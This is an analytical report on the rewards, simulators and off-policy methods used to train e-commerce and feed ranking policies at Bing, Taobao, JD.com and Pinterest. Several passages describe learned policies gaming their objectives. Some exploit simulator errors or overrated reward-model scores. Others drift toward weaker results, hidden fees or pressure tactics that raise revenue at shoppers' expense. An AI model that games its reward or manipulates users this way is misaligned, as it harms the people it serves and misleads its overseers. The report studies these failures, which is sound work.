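A session here is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't measure success. Queries per session should normally fall as results improve, because people find their answers faster, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its success criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

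Suppose 100 users each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 2,000 queries. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 2,200. If the same users then cut back to nine sessions each, the total falls to 1,980, and the drop in sessions per user shows that they are returning less often.

Microsoft researchers Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, also report an experiment that made search results worse on purpose. It involved 2.2 million users of a large search engine in early 2011. For 47 days, about half of them received results from an older, less accurate ranking algorithm. Sessions per user, the measure Bing favoured, rose for the first three days and then began to fall. The fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks.

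Signs of extra effort appeared much sooner. Queries per session were more than 2% higher on the first day, and the share of queries that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on the page dropped immediately.

Most users hardly noticed the change, because the top few results often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people who first saw badly degraded results after the third week. These people had 5% fewer sessions than comparable users in the first few days, and 20% fewer at the worst point. They also shifted to easier searches. Navigational queries, which people use to reach a site they already know, rose from about 40% of their searches to as much as 64%. Their click-through rate dropped and then returned to normal, because easy searches usually end in a click, so anyone tracking only that rate would mistake their loss of trust for a recovery.

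Given these results, a reinforcement learning policy that updated daily on sessions per user could have shifted toward the worse ranking in its first days. Waiting several weeks avoids this, but by then each user has seen hundreds of results, and it is hard to tell which ones caused a change. Song and colleagues found that weekly session counts were almost useless for predicting whether a person's use would rise or fall the following week. When they added clicks, session length and other signs of effort, their model was right 72% of the time.

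Shops that sell advertising space among their search results have the same incentive as Bing. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list weakening unpaid results, which makes paid positions more valuable, as one way a platform can exploit its users. Bing did this by accident, but a policy rewarded for advertising revenue could learn to weaken unpaid results without anyone intending it.

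One safeguard is to accept a change that raises revenue only if measures of user experience hold steady. Bing (2013) applied this rule to a design that gave advertisements additional links. Revenue rose but the user measures got worse, probably because the links took up space. Bing then reduced the average number of advertisements per search. The user measures returned to neutral, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. This safeguard can miss harms that the user measures don't capture or that appear only after the test ends.

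### Whether a purchase shows that the buyer values the product

Unlike Bing's users, a shop's customers pay, so a purchase is better evidence of value than a click. How much better depends on what buyers know and how they choose.

In August 2015, the ticket marketplace StubHub tested the effect of hiding fees in an experiment covering several million users. Half of the US visitors saw the full price from the start, while the other half saw prices without the fee, about 15%, until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that the second group spent about 21% more and was 14% more likely to complete a purchase. At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets.

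Everyone saw the total before paying, so all these purchases were voluntary. But people who saw the full price while comparing tickets bought fewer and cheaper ones, and their choices seem better informed. Those who saw the fee only at checkout also went back to look at more listings, which suggests they found prices hard to compare. After the experiment, StubHub hid the fee until checkout for everyone, and sellers responded by listing better seats.

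Making discounts harder to find can have a similar effect. Ngwe, Ferreira and Teixeira (2019), in *The impact of increasing search frictions on online shopping behavior*, tested this on about 350,000 shoppers at an online retailer, and Zeng summarises the results in *Shoppers Will Buy Full Price When Discounts Are Harder to Find*. Some shoppers saw a version of the shop with fewer ways to sort products, no link to the sale section, or no percentage discounts displayed, while prices and stock stayed the same. In these versions, the proportion of shoppers who bought something rose by 25%, shoppers stayed 20 seconds longer, and the gross margin on each product rose by 3 percentage points. A reward based on browsing length, purchases or GMV would probably have favoured all three versions.

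It is less clear how many shoppers were worse off. The most price-sensitive shoppers did not change what they bought. The others looked at more products, and some may have found one they preferred. But shoppers lost money if they paid full price only because the link to the sale was missing, and the retailer counted that loss as revenue. The retailer could estimate how often this happened by checking whether the same product, or a close substitute, was on sale at the time.

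Impulse buying raises a different doubt, because an impulse buyer may know the price. In the kettle example, a price makes the gadget less attractive, but a shopper who is tempted enough will still buy it. Anwar and colleagues cite research that found gaps between what people want and what they do in shopping, saving and smoking.

Returns also weaken the argument, because a buyer who can send the product back hasn't yet given up the money. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) models shoppers who order a product to find out whether it suits them. Someone who orders a dress in two sizes has made two purchases and plans to keep at most one. A platform can correct for this by counting only the orders people keep, or by including returns in its ranking. According to *The Limits of Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2026), Amazon says its search rankings take account of return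 rates.

A purchase also reflects what the buyer believed about the product. If a listing exaggerates a phone's battery life, its sales measure demand for the phone as described. Complaints and refunds for goods that don't match their descriptions would help reveal this. Making quality easier to check before purchase can leave shoppers worse off, as Gao and Ma (2026) show in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*. In their model, a platform has its own reasons to promote a product, and shoppers can check its quality, which takes attention. A false recommendation earns money from people who would accept it anyway, but it also prompts others to check. If the platform can commit to a policy in advance, easier checking can increase false recommendations and harm shoppers, for example when some shoppers are careful and others naive. Without that commitment, easier checking never increases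 false recommendations. A fixed ranking policy that handles millions of searches is arguably closer to the case with commitment.

Accurate recommendations can still lead to a poor purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an AI assistant that correctly picks the two best products for a shopper, who then gives too much weight to whichever stands out, price or quality. Some shoppers switch to a cheaper product and lose more in quality than they save. They are worse off than they were without the assistant, even though it recommended their best option and the price of that option had fallen.

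### GMV and what the platform wants

A GMV reward counts a purchase at 80 as twice as good as a purchase at 40. Franck and Peitz offer a simple scoring rule that makes the treatment of price explicit:

score = v − αp

Here v is the product's value to this shopper before price, p is now its price, and α sets how much the price counts against the product. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth 100 to a shopper and is priced at 80, and another is worth 90 and is priced at 50. At α = 0, the rule selects the first pair because 100 is more than 90. At α = 1, it selects the second because the shopper gains 40 from it after paying, compared with 20 from the first. If both pairs cost the same to make, α = 0 is the right choice for someone who cares equally about buyers and sellers, because the price only moves money from one to the other.

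If the two pairs sell equally often, the first earns a higher GMV reward, in the ratio 80 to 50. Higher prices usually reduce sales, which limits the effect, as Greminger found with hotels. Splitting GMV into the number of orders and the average price would show where a gain came from. A rise in the average price with no change in quality would be a warning sign.

The ranking rule can also change prices. If cheaper products rank higher, sellers have a reason to cut prices. In Zhang's model, which includes this response, sellers as a group earn the most under rules that rank by quality and ignore price.

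Platforms have many reasons to choose a reward other than the shopper's benefit. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, start from a benchmark of independent advice and list fifteen other objectives that can pull recommendations away from it. They sort these into three groups:

- Immediate value: earning from other sellers' transactions, selling the platform's own products, extracting more money from users, selling sponsored recommendations, creating space for advertisements, and learning users' preferences.
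- Future value: keeping users engaged, shaping how they perceive the options, steering demand for operational reasons, making them more dependent on the company's other services, and protecting the platform's position as the gateway to customers.
- Influence, welfare and integrity: persuading users on behalf of others, ideological or social influence, public welfare, and the platform's own integrity and safety.

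Some of these can serve shoppers well. Removing fraudulent sellers protects buyers, and a platform that learns someone's size can recommend clothes that fit. But most of the common rewards match one of the commercial objectives. GMV suits a platform that takes a commission on each sale, advertising revenue comes from sponsored positions, and return visits measure retention. Franck and Peitz note that users and sellers often can't tell from outside whether a product is at the top because it is relevant or because someone paid.

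### Return visits at Pinterest

Return visits seem to avoid some of these problems, since people should eventually abandon a service that wastes their time or money. But they are hard to use as a reward, because a return may come days later and it is hard to tell which of the many things a person saw brought them back. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits, and they call the resulting rewards "downstream rewards".

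Researchers selected people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They recorded what each person did on a particular day and whether that person then used the app on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% did. A model trained on the recorded behaviour identified these people moderately well. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, it gave the first a higher score 65% to 70% of the time.

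Clicks were misleading because their relationship to future use depended on how they were counted. People who clicked more than usual on a given day were more likely to become regular users. But when Wang and colleagues divided clicks by the number of images displayed, a higher rate than usual was associated with less future use. Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted more future use whether counted in total or per image displayed. Wang and colleagues built three rewards from these and similar findings.

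The main one looks at everything a user does in the rest of the session after opening a recommended image. If r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after it, and so on, and γ is again the discount rate, the reward is:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values, and merely opening another image is worth nothing.

Another reward penalises images that people open and quickly abandon. The third favours images that a person engages with although they differ from that person's past interests.

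The ranking model learns to predict the first two from logs and adds these predictions, suitably weighted, to its predictions of immediate actions. Wang and colleagues handle the third by counting the relevant training examples twice. They borrow the discounted sum from reinforcement learning but use ordinary supervised prediction, because they consider reinforcement learning difficult to run in a system of this size.

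In live tests lasting three to four weeks, a version of the main reward raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and time in the app by 0.10%. Wang and colleagues also report a 0.1% rise in weekly users from rewarding deeper sessions. The penalty for abandoned images at first applied to any image that a user left within a second without taking further action. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less engaged and less likely to stay. These users often took useful actions after shorter looks, so the one-second limit had penalised images that they liked. With a half-second limit for them, use did not fall among either regular or less regular users. Unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40%, and people hid or reported fewer images.

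### Satisfaction or habit

The drop in hidden and reported images suggests that people liked the recommendations more. The other measures are less conclusive. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user does any of several things, including running a search or opening an image, and a frustrated user might do both. Wang and colleagues also found that the median gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after briefer ones, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Someone with a strong habit or a free evening would probably stay longer and come back sooner. Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta are similarly cautious in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) about their own measure, whether users of an AI assistant return within six hours.

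In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, so a return visit is good evidence that the user expects to get something from it, though perhaps very little. If habit also makes people open the app, a return visit doesn't show even that. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model omits one feature of addiction, that past use changes how much a person gets from future use.

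In shopping, a satisfied customer may have no reason to come back soon. Someone who has bought the right washing machine won't need another for years. A short gap between visits is a more plausible sign of satisfaction for groceries than for furniture, so using the same reward for quick return visits across all products would favour some kinds of product over others.

Many users in Song and colleagues' experiment kept coming back to the degraded search engine, but used it for easier searches. A shop could therefore check whether returning customers still use its rankings to choose between unfamiliar products, or come back only to reorder things they already know by name.

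## Training a ranking policy from logs, simulators and live traffic

A ranking policy needs a lot of experience to learn which rankings earn the chosen reward. Engineers can get that experience from live shoppers, simulated shoppers, or an earlier system's logs. Between 2016 and 2018, Alibaba's search engineers tried live traffic and simulation, while JD.com's feed engineers used logs. Newer models have since taken over much of this work, but the early papers describe the training in unusual detail, and later systems still have the same difficulties.

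### Why sales are hard to learn from

In the search session MDP, a purchase ends the session, so at most one page per session earns a reward. Hu and colleagues point out that, as a result, zero rewards vastly outnumber sales, and the sales vary widely in price.

Suppose a page sells to 2% of the shoppers who see it, with half the sales at a price of 20 and half at 180. If the reward is the sale price, it averages 2 per view, with a standard deviation of 18. To distinguish this page from one that earns 10% more, with a margin of two standard errors, the engineers would need about 65,000 views of each. If every sale were at 100, they would need about 39,000. Taobao has plenty of traffic in total, but not for every combination of query, shopper and page.

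### DPG-FBE step by step

Hu and colleagues use an algorithm called deterministic policy gradient with full backup estimation (DPG-FBE). It uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the ranking policy, which takes the state and outputs the feature weights for the next page. The critic takes a state and a set of weights and estimates Q, the expected sales from the rest of the session. "Deterministic" means the actor always gives the same weights in the same state. Hu and colleagues preferred this to a policy that draws its weights at random, because random policies tend to need more data when each action consists of many numbers.

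Training repeats four steps for each search session:

1. The actor chooses weights for each page, and the system adds some random noise so that it also tries rankings the actor would not have chosen.
2. After the session, the system updates three models, which predict the conversion probability b, the continuing probability c and the average price m for a given page history. A sale at 80 counts as a "yes" for b, a "no" for c and an example price of 80 for m.
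3. The system moves the critic's estimate for each page towards b × m + c × Q(next), where Q(next) is the critic's own estimate for the following page.
4. The system adjusts the actor in whatever direction the critic predicts will raise sales. If the critic estimates that slightly more weight on product ratings would help in this state, the actor's parameters shift to give ratings more weight.

The third step is unusual because it uses the expected value of everything the shopper might do, while an ordinary algorithm uses what the shopper actually did. For the page described above, suppose c is 0.7 and Q(next) is 3. The ordinary target is then 20 or 180 if the shopper buys, 3 if they continue and 0 if they leave. The DPG-FBE target is always 0.02 × 100 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If the critic's current estimate is 3.5 and each update closes a tenth of the gap, DPG-FBE moves the estimate to 3.56. With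 the ordinary method, a single sale at 180 would move it to 21.15.

The drawback of this stability is that the policy depends on the accuracy of the three models. If m is too high for pages of expensive dresses, the critic's estimates will have the same error on every such page. The models keep learning from new sessions, which should correct errors on common pages sooner than on rare ones.

The continuation model is especially sensitive to errors. The published algorithm records that the shopper continued whenever a page does not end in a sale, even if the shopper left. Followed literally, this would train the model to predict that nobody leaves without buying. In the example, c would rise to 0.98 and the value of the page to 4.94, and the policy would overvalue holding good products back for later pages. The mistake is probably in the paper and not in the system that ran on Taobao, but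 someone checking such a system should compare predicted and actual departures.

### What Alibaba's three results compare

Hu and colleagues report gains in a simulation, in a week-long A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions on live users) and on a day of heavy promotions.

| Setting | DPG-FBE compared with | Gain in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated dress shoppers | Rankers that treat each page separately | Over 40% |
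| Taobao, one week | DDPG, which learns from sampled rewards | 2.7% to 4.3% each day |
| Taobao, Singles' Day 2016 | A ranker trained offline | Over 30% |

The engineers drew the simulator's 1,000 dresses from a distribution fitted to Taobao's dress category and described each by 20 features. For each page of ten, a model fitted to real behaviour gave the probability that a shopper would click, buy, turn the page or leave. Each algorithm ran for 100,000 sessions, and the published results are averages over 50 runs. The five other rankers did much worse than both DPG-FBE and DDPG. This shows that planning across pages helps when earlier pages affect later choices, as they do by design in this simulator, but not how strongly earlier pages affect real shoppers' choices.

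The week-long test involved real shoppers, but both versions used reinforcement learning with the same reward. The 2.7% to 4.3% gain therefore came from replacing sampled rewards with expected ones. A shop deciding whether to adopt reinforcement learning would want a comparison with its existing ranker.

The Singles' Day result comes closest to that, but DPG-FBE had two advantages over the baseline. It planned across pages, and it learned from live sessions during the day, while the baseline had been trained beforehand. Offers and demand change quickly on Singles' Day, so fresh data alone could explain much of the gain. A page-by-page ranker with the same live updates would have been a fairer baseline. Hu and colleagues also give no margin of error and do not say how they divided shoppers between the two systems.

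Even if the 30% is accurate, it is weak evidence of lasting benefit. On 11 November people buy things they have been putting off, so a ranking can raise the day's total by bringing forward purchases from later weeks. The result is GMV "at the end of that day", before buyers could have returned many purchases, and one day of data cannot show whether those buyers shopped there again.

### Virtual Taobao's simulated customers

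A policy that learns on live traffic gives some shoppers poor results while it is still bad. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, tried to avoid this by training the policy on simulated customers. But they gathered their data, about 400 million records, by running a random ranking policy on part of Taobao's live traffic, so some shoppers still got poor results.

Shi and colleagues generated the customers with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates customers, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves through competition with the other. The standard version produced mainly the most common kinds of customer, so they added a bonus for variety and a penalty for departing from the real mix of customer types. With these changes, a million simulated customers closely matched the real proportions by query category and purchasing power.

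The simulated customers also had to behave realistically. The simplest approach is to train a model to copy the recorded reactions, but customers were reacting to the old ranking policy, and their behaviour may not carry over to a new one. Shi and colleagues instead trained a customer model and a search engine model together, letting them interact and rewarding both when a discriminator could not tell their sessions from real ones. On each page, a simulated customer could buy, go to the next page or leave.

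The team tested how quickly a simulator goes out of date by training policies in simulators built from one day's data and running them in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy trained on copied reactions lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than random ranking.

A policy can also exploit a simulator's errors. If 100 ranking rules each lead to a sale on 10% of pages, and a simulator's estimates are wrong by up to two percentage points in either direction, a policy that selects the rule with the highest estimate will appear to sell on nearly 12% of pages but will still sell on 10% in live traffic. The more rules the policy can search through, the more likely it is to find one with a large favourable error. Shi and colleagues saw this with a powerful training algorithm, whose policies could do well in the simulator and poorly on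 Taobao.

The simulator was most accurate for rankings similar to those in its data. Shi and colleagues could not measure that similarity directly, but they noticed that most past actions were vectors with a small norm, or length. Their action norm constraint therefore reduces the reward for long ones:

adjusted reward = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, and ‖a‖ is the length of the action. With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of length 0.51 keeps two-thirds of its reward and one of length 1.01 keeps half. On live traffic, policies trained with this constraint always led to higher sales than those trained without it. Length is a crude measure of similarity, because two actions of the same length can produce very different rankings.

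In the final live tests, 10.1% of the pages displayed by the policy trained in Virtual Taobao led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two supervised methods. Its revenue was over 2% higher. Both supervised methods had learned from the same records to imitate the rankings that preceded purchases. The result is good evidence that what a policy learns in a simulator can work on real shoppers, but the comparison did not include Taobao's regular ranker.

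### FeedRec's reward and its simulator

FeedRec, built by Zou and colleagues, learned from 17 days of logs collected in July 2018 from about 472,000 users. Its framework can reward clicks, time spent (dwell time), browsing depth and return visits. The version they tested used three of these:

reward = clicks + 0.005 × items scrolled through + 0.005 × β / days until the next visit

where β is a constant. Dwell time served as an input from which the model inferred the user's interests, and not as part of this reward.

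An average visit in the logs had 2.04 clicks and a scroll depth of 13.34 items, so clicks contributed 2.04 to the reward and scrolling only 0.07. When Zou and colleagues raised the weight on scrolling or on return visits above 0.005, the estimated depth and frequency of visits kept rising, but estimated clicks fell. A platform that used those higher weights would be favoring longer or more frequent visits over showing items that people wanted to open.

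FeedRec's value network, like DPG-FBE's critic, learns partly from its own estimates of what will happen later. This is risky when the data are fixed. If the network overrates an item that the old system rarely displayed, no new user feedback corrects the error, and it spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. In Zou and colleagues' tests, two standard methods improved for about 40 rounds of training and then rapidly got worse.

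To prevent this, a second network simulates users. It predicts how a user responds to each item, how long they spend on it, whether they leave and how soon they return. The value network learned from both simulated and real visits, and its estimated performance stayed stable.

FeedRec's reported results are impressive, with an estimated 4.03 clicks per visit compared with 2.56 for the best rival method, and an estimated 3.9 days between visits compared with 5.7. But Zou and colleagues did not test FeedRec on live users. Oddly, a version rewarded only for quick returns scored more clicks per visit (3.72) than a version rewarded only for clicks (2.62). Return visits may be a better training signal, even for clicks, or the estimates may have been unreliable.

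### How reweighting works, and when it fails

The estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to predict the results of another. It gives each logged event a weight:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the old policy chose at random between two kettles, and the new policy would choose between them with different probabilities:

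| | Kettle A | Kettle B |
|---|---|---|
| Times displayed under the old policy | 900 | 100 |
| Purchases | 45 | 8 |
| Probability under the old policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 0.22 | 8 |

The old policy sold a kettle on 5.3% of displays. The estimate for the new policy is (45 × 0.22 + 8 × 8) / 1,000, or 7.4%, calculated without showing anyone the new ranking.

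This estimate depends heavily on eight purchases. If there had by chance been only four, the estimate would have been 4.2%, and with twelve it would have been 10.6%. The effective sample size measures how much data the estimate effectively uses. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which for these 1,000 displays is only about 155.

Sessions reduce the effective sample size much further because the weights for successive pages multiply. If every shopper saw two pages, each with the same choice, 1,000 sessions would have an effective sample size of about 24. With three pages, it would be less than four. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop that offers discounts to 40 customers in a row. For some of the policies tested, 500 logged runs had an effective sample size of about 1.5.

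Engineers often cap the weights to limit the influence of rare events, and FeedRec capped them at 5. In the kettle example, that cap lowers the estimate to 5.0%, so the better policy looks worse than the old one. FeedRec therefore also divides by the total of the capped weights, which brings the estimate back to 7.1%.

That correction fails if the cap affects some customers more than others. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a tenth of customers are registered and worth 10 each, and the rest are worth 1. A new policy raises the value of registered customers to 12 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the new policy treats registered customers very differently than the old one did, so the cap removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The estimate comes out at 1.8,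 below the old policy's 1.9, so the company rejects the new policy even though it is better.

Gilotte and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo also compared such estimates with the results of 39 live A/B tests. For the type of estimator that FeedRec used, the correlation between estimated and actual gains was only 0.24, and the estimator missed about a third of the real improvements. Applying the correction separately to each context raised the correlation to 0.49. These tests concerned single displays, and estimates for whole sessions, like FeedRec's, are harder to make.

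Reweighting also requires an accurate probability that the old system would show each item. FeedRec's log contained the old system's ranking score for each item, and Zou and colleagues used that score as the probability. This is correct only if the old system chose items at random with those probabilities. If it always showed the highest-scoring item, the log contains no evidence about how the same user would have responded to the others.

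In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) note that logs rarely cover enough situations to find the best possible policy. At Meta, they instead estimated the long-term value of each recommendation under the policy already in use, then adjusted that policy to favour recommendations with higher values. Because the data came from that same policy, they did not need to reweight them. In a six-week A/B test, the adjusted policy produced significantly more conversions, such as purchases and subscriptions.

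### What platforms kept from these systems

Rawat's survey of field deployments finds that where reinforcement learning has lasted, companies mostly use it for one narrow part of a larger system. At YouTube, for example, a policy trained on reweighted logs supplied candidate videos, and a separate model ranked them. One change to this policy raised viewing time by 0.85%. Raising the cap on the weights on the logged data from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

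Taobao used a similar arrangement in 2021 for products new to the site. A reinforcement learning model estimated each product's value over its early life, and the ranker combined this estimate with the usual click prediction, within fixed limits. In a week-long test, sales of new products rose by 18%, a figure that doesn't include other products. Across the deployments in the survey, gains over live systems ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and on historical data ranged from tens of percent to over 100%. FeedRec's near-doubling of clicks per visit over the logged average belongs with the simulated and historical results.

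Taobao now also uses reinforcement learning to train language models. *TaoSR-AGRL* (2025) describes one that judges how well products match a query, rather than choosing feature weights to maximise a session's sales. Another newer approach is generative retrieval, in which a model writes out product identifiers. Besides the search system described by Zhan and colleagues, Taobao has tested a generative retrieval system on its homepage feed. *RankGR* (2026) reports that the feed system supplied about half of the products displayed during a week in January and raised the number of transactions by 0.57%.

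*Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) traces a shift in simulated shoppers from statistical models of product features to language models that play the part of a shopper, and more recently to language models trained on real browsing records. These simulators still make systematic errors. *CustomerSim* (2026) reports that even leading models often accept products with features that their assigned shopper is supposed to refuse. Training reduced this problem but did not remove it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the effect of such errors as an "easy mode" for the systems under test.

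The error is worst for people who don't want to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and its customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. The simulated messages were accurate for people who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25% of real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did.

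After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers appeared to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A policy trained on these simulations would overestimate how well pressure works. Instructing the model that the customer could lose interest barely helped, because the simulated versions of customers who eventually bought then became too reluctant. These results come from sales chats, but training a ranking policy on simulated shoppers who rarely give up on a search would cause a similar error.

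*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) still calls live A/B tests the gold standard and uses reweighting to make them more precise when the two versions being compared are similar.

### What the data hide from an auditor

An auditor can also use logs, simulators and live traffic to check whether a ranking policy harms shoppers, but all three were designed for training. A log contains the products shoppers saw and what they did next. Unless the platform also saves the products it considered but didn't show, the auditor can't check whether a cheaper equivalent was available.

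Logs also don't record why users behave as they do. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023) trains recommenders by comparing pairs of user histories. It ranks a history of increasingly frequent and longer visits above one of declining activity. It treats the increase as a sign of satisfaction, but an increasingly compulsive user would produce the same history.

Logs are also limited because the people in them have already adapted to the old policy. In Rawat's simulated shop, customers judge each discount against the average of earlier ones. The best policy was to offer no discounts, so that customers stopped expecting them. Rawat's log contained every size of discount, chosen at random, but customers in it nearly always expected some discount. In three-quarters of the situations that arose under the best policy, customers expected smaller discounts than in 99% of those in the log. A log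 of varied rankings could fail to reveal harm for the same reason, because it may contain almost nobody who has been shown one manipulative ranking for months.

A simulator can leave out such effects entirely. In Virtual Taobao, turning the page changes only the page number, and once a customer leaves, the simulator generates a new one. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a student project report, criticises the simulator because the policy's actions have no effect on the user's next round. The report also notes that Virtual Taobao contains no actual products, only vectors that stand for the ranking. An audit run there therefore could not show whether a policy changes customers' tastes or misleads them about products.

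Live traffic contains real reactions to real products, but the policy keeps changing. Taobao's system replaced the stored policy every time it learned from new sessions, so a complaint might concern a policy that no longer existed. To investigate it, an auditor would need dated copies of the policy and a record of the random noise added to each ranking. DPG-FBE would then be relatively easy to inspect, because it outputs only 27 weights for each page. The auditor could change one fact about the shopper, such as how much they usually spend, and see whether the weight on price changes.

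## Training generative search models against learned reward models

Taobao's 2018 search policy produced 27 weights for each page, and a fixed formula turned them into a ranking. Several systems that Chinese platforms described in 2025 and 2026 instead use generative retrieval, in which a language model generates the identifiers of products to show from the shopper's history and, in a search, the query. Engineers first train the model to imitate logged behaviour, then often tune it with reinforcement learning.

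A generative search model can output the identifier of a product that the shopper never saw, so the log contains no reaction to it. Engineers often estimate the missing feedback with a reward model, a second model that predicts how the shopper would respond or rates the product's quality. The search model can then score well by finding products that shoppers want or products that the reward model overrates.

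### Writing a product as three numbers

A language model writes by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, and a marketplace has too many products to give each its own word. Engineers therefore describe each product with a semantic ID, a short sequence of numbers that runs from general to specific. In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) build these IDs for JD.com's homepage feed. One model turns a product's picture and description into a vector, a long list of numbers that places similar products close together. A clustering algorithm finds the cluster centre nearest to that vector, and the cluster's number becomes the first part of the ID. The algorithm then subtracts the centre from the vector and clusters what is left to get the second number, and repeats this step to get the third. Similar products share their first number and often their second.

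Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Retrieval for E-commerce Search with Semantic Cluster IDs*, built a version for search on Alibaba's Tmall app. Each ID has three numbers, such as 73-55-608, and stands for a small cluster of similar products, 4.2 on average. The first number follows the shop's product categories. It has 2,048 options and the other two have 1,024 each, which allows over two billion IDs. The system's 21 million products need only about 5 million of them, so nearly all possible IDs are invalid. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model generates an invalid ID. The system can't match the ID to a product, so shoppers never see it, but it wastes a place among the candidates.

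To get many products from one request, the system uses beam search, which extends several partial IDs at once and keeps the most likely ones at each step. The probabilities the model assigns depend partly on how the engineers numbered the products. In Taobao's TSGR, Zhan and colleagues use the first two numbers of each ID for the type of product and the third for its rank by recent clicks within its cluster. Low third numbers appear in many more clusters than high ones, so the model gets more training on generating them.

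Each cluster can also have up to three further orderings for particular search terms. For a search that includes "magnetic", the system orders phone cases by the clicks they received in searches with that word, which moves magnetic cases up. This helps shoppers when clicks reflect quality. But even before any reward is applied, a good new case with no clicks gets a high number and is less likely to be retrieved.

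### GRPO with a group of four

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training a language model in mathematics. Taobao's 2018 algorithm, DPG-FBE, needed a critic to estimate how good each decision was. GRPO dispenses with the critic and compares several answers to the same request:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for one shopper and query, usually by sampling at random from its own probabilities.
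2. The reward function scores each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of the numbers in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

In the standard version, clipping limits the fourth step. With a 20% limit, the model gains nothing further in that update by making a number more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Many systems also penalize the model for drifting too far from its state before reinforcement learning.

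Zhu and colleagues use a simple reward that shows how this works. An ID earns 1 if it matches a product that the shopper clicked or bought, 0.5 if it matches one that the shopper saw but didn't click, 0.1 if it is merely valid and 0 if it is invalid. Suppose a group of four contains one of each:

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked product | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.52 |
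| Displayed product | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Other valid product | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.76 |
| Invalid ID | 0 | −0.4 | −1.02 |

The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.394. Training makes the model more likely to write the first two IDs and less likely to write the others. The third product might have suited the shopper best, but the earlier system didn't display it, so its reward is only slightly higher than that of a meaningless ID. A reward taken only from the log therefore trains the model to match the earlier system's choices.

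Advantages are also relative, so a poor output can still have a positive one. If three outputs are valid products that nobody saw and the fourth is invalid, each of the three gets an advantage of 0.58. If all four are valid but unseen, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that shopper from the group. Because clicks are rare, Zhu and colleagues add a few products that the shopper clicked or saw to each group. Without these products, GRPO slightly improved the model's first guess but reduced the share of clicked products among its ten best guesses from 52.06% to 51.96%. With two added products, the share rose to 52.21%. These differences are tiny, and the 1.15% rise in GMV that Zhu and colleagues report from a live test came from their whole retrieval method.

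A reward model avoids the shortage of clicks because it can score any product. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small errors in its scores. If the model scores four products at 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The gap of 0.02 between the highest and lowest scores could easily be noise, but it produces an update about as strong as the one in the table.

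### What each system rewards

Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on Taobao search with a reward of predicted click rate times predicted conversion rate (the chance that a click leads to an order). This product estimates the chance of an order each time an item appears and, unlike GMV, doesn't depend on price. For each query, the model generated 32 candidates. Training gave +1 to the ten with the highest predictions and −1 to the ten with the lowest.

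The reward has no separate term for relevance, although Zhan and colleagues describe it as steering the model towards relevant products. The whole procedure raised the hit rate, the share of logged products that appeared among the model's top 1,000, from 82.2% to 82.8%. A supervised module that ranked the candidates by their predicted appeal reached 86.5%, so Taobao deployed that instead. The 1.64% rise in GMV in TSGR's live test therefore did not come from reinforcement learning.

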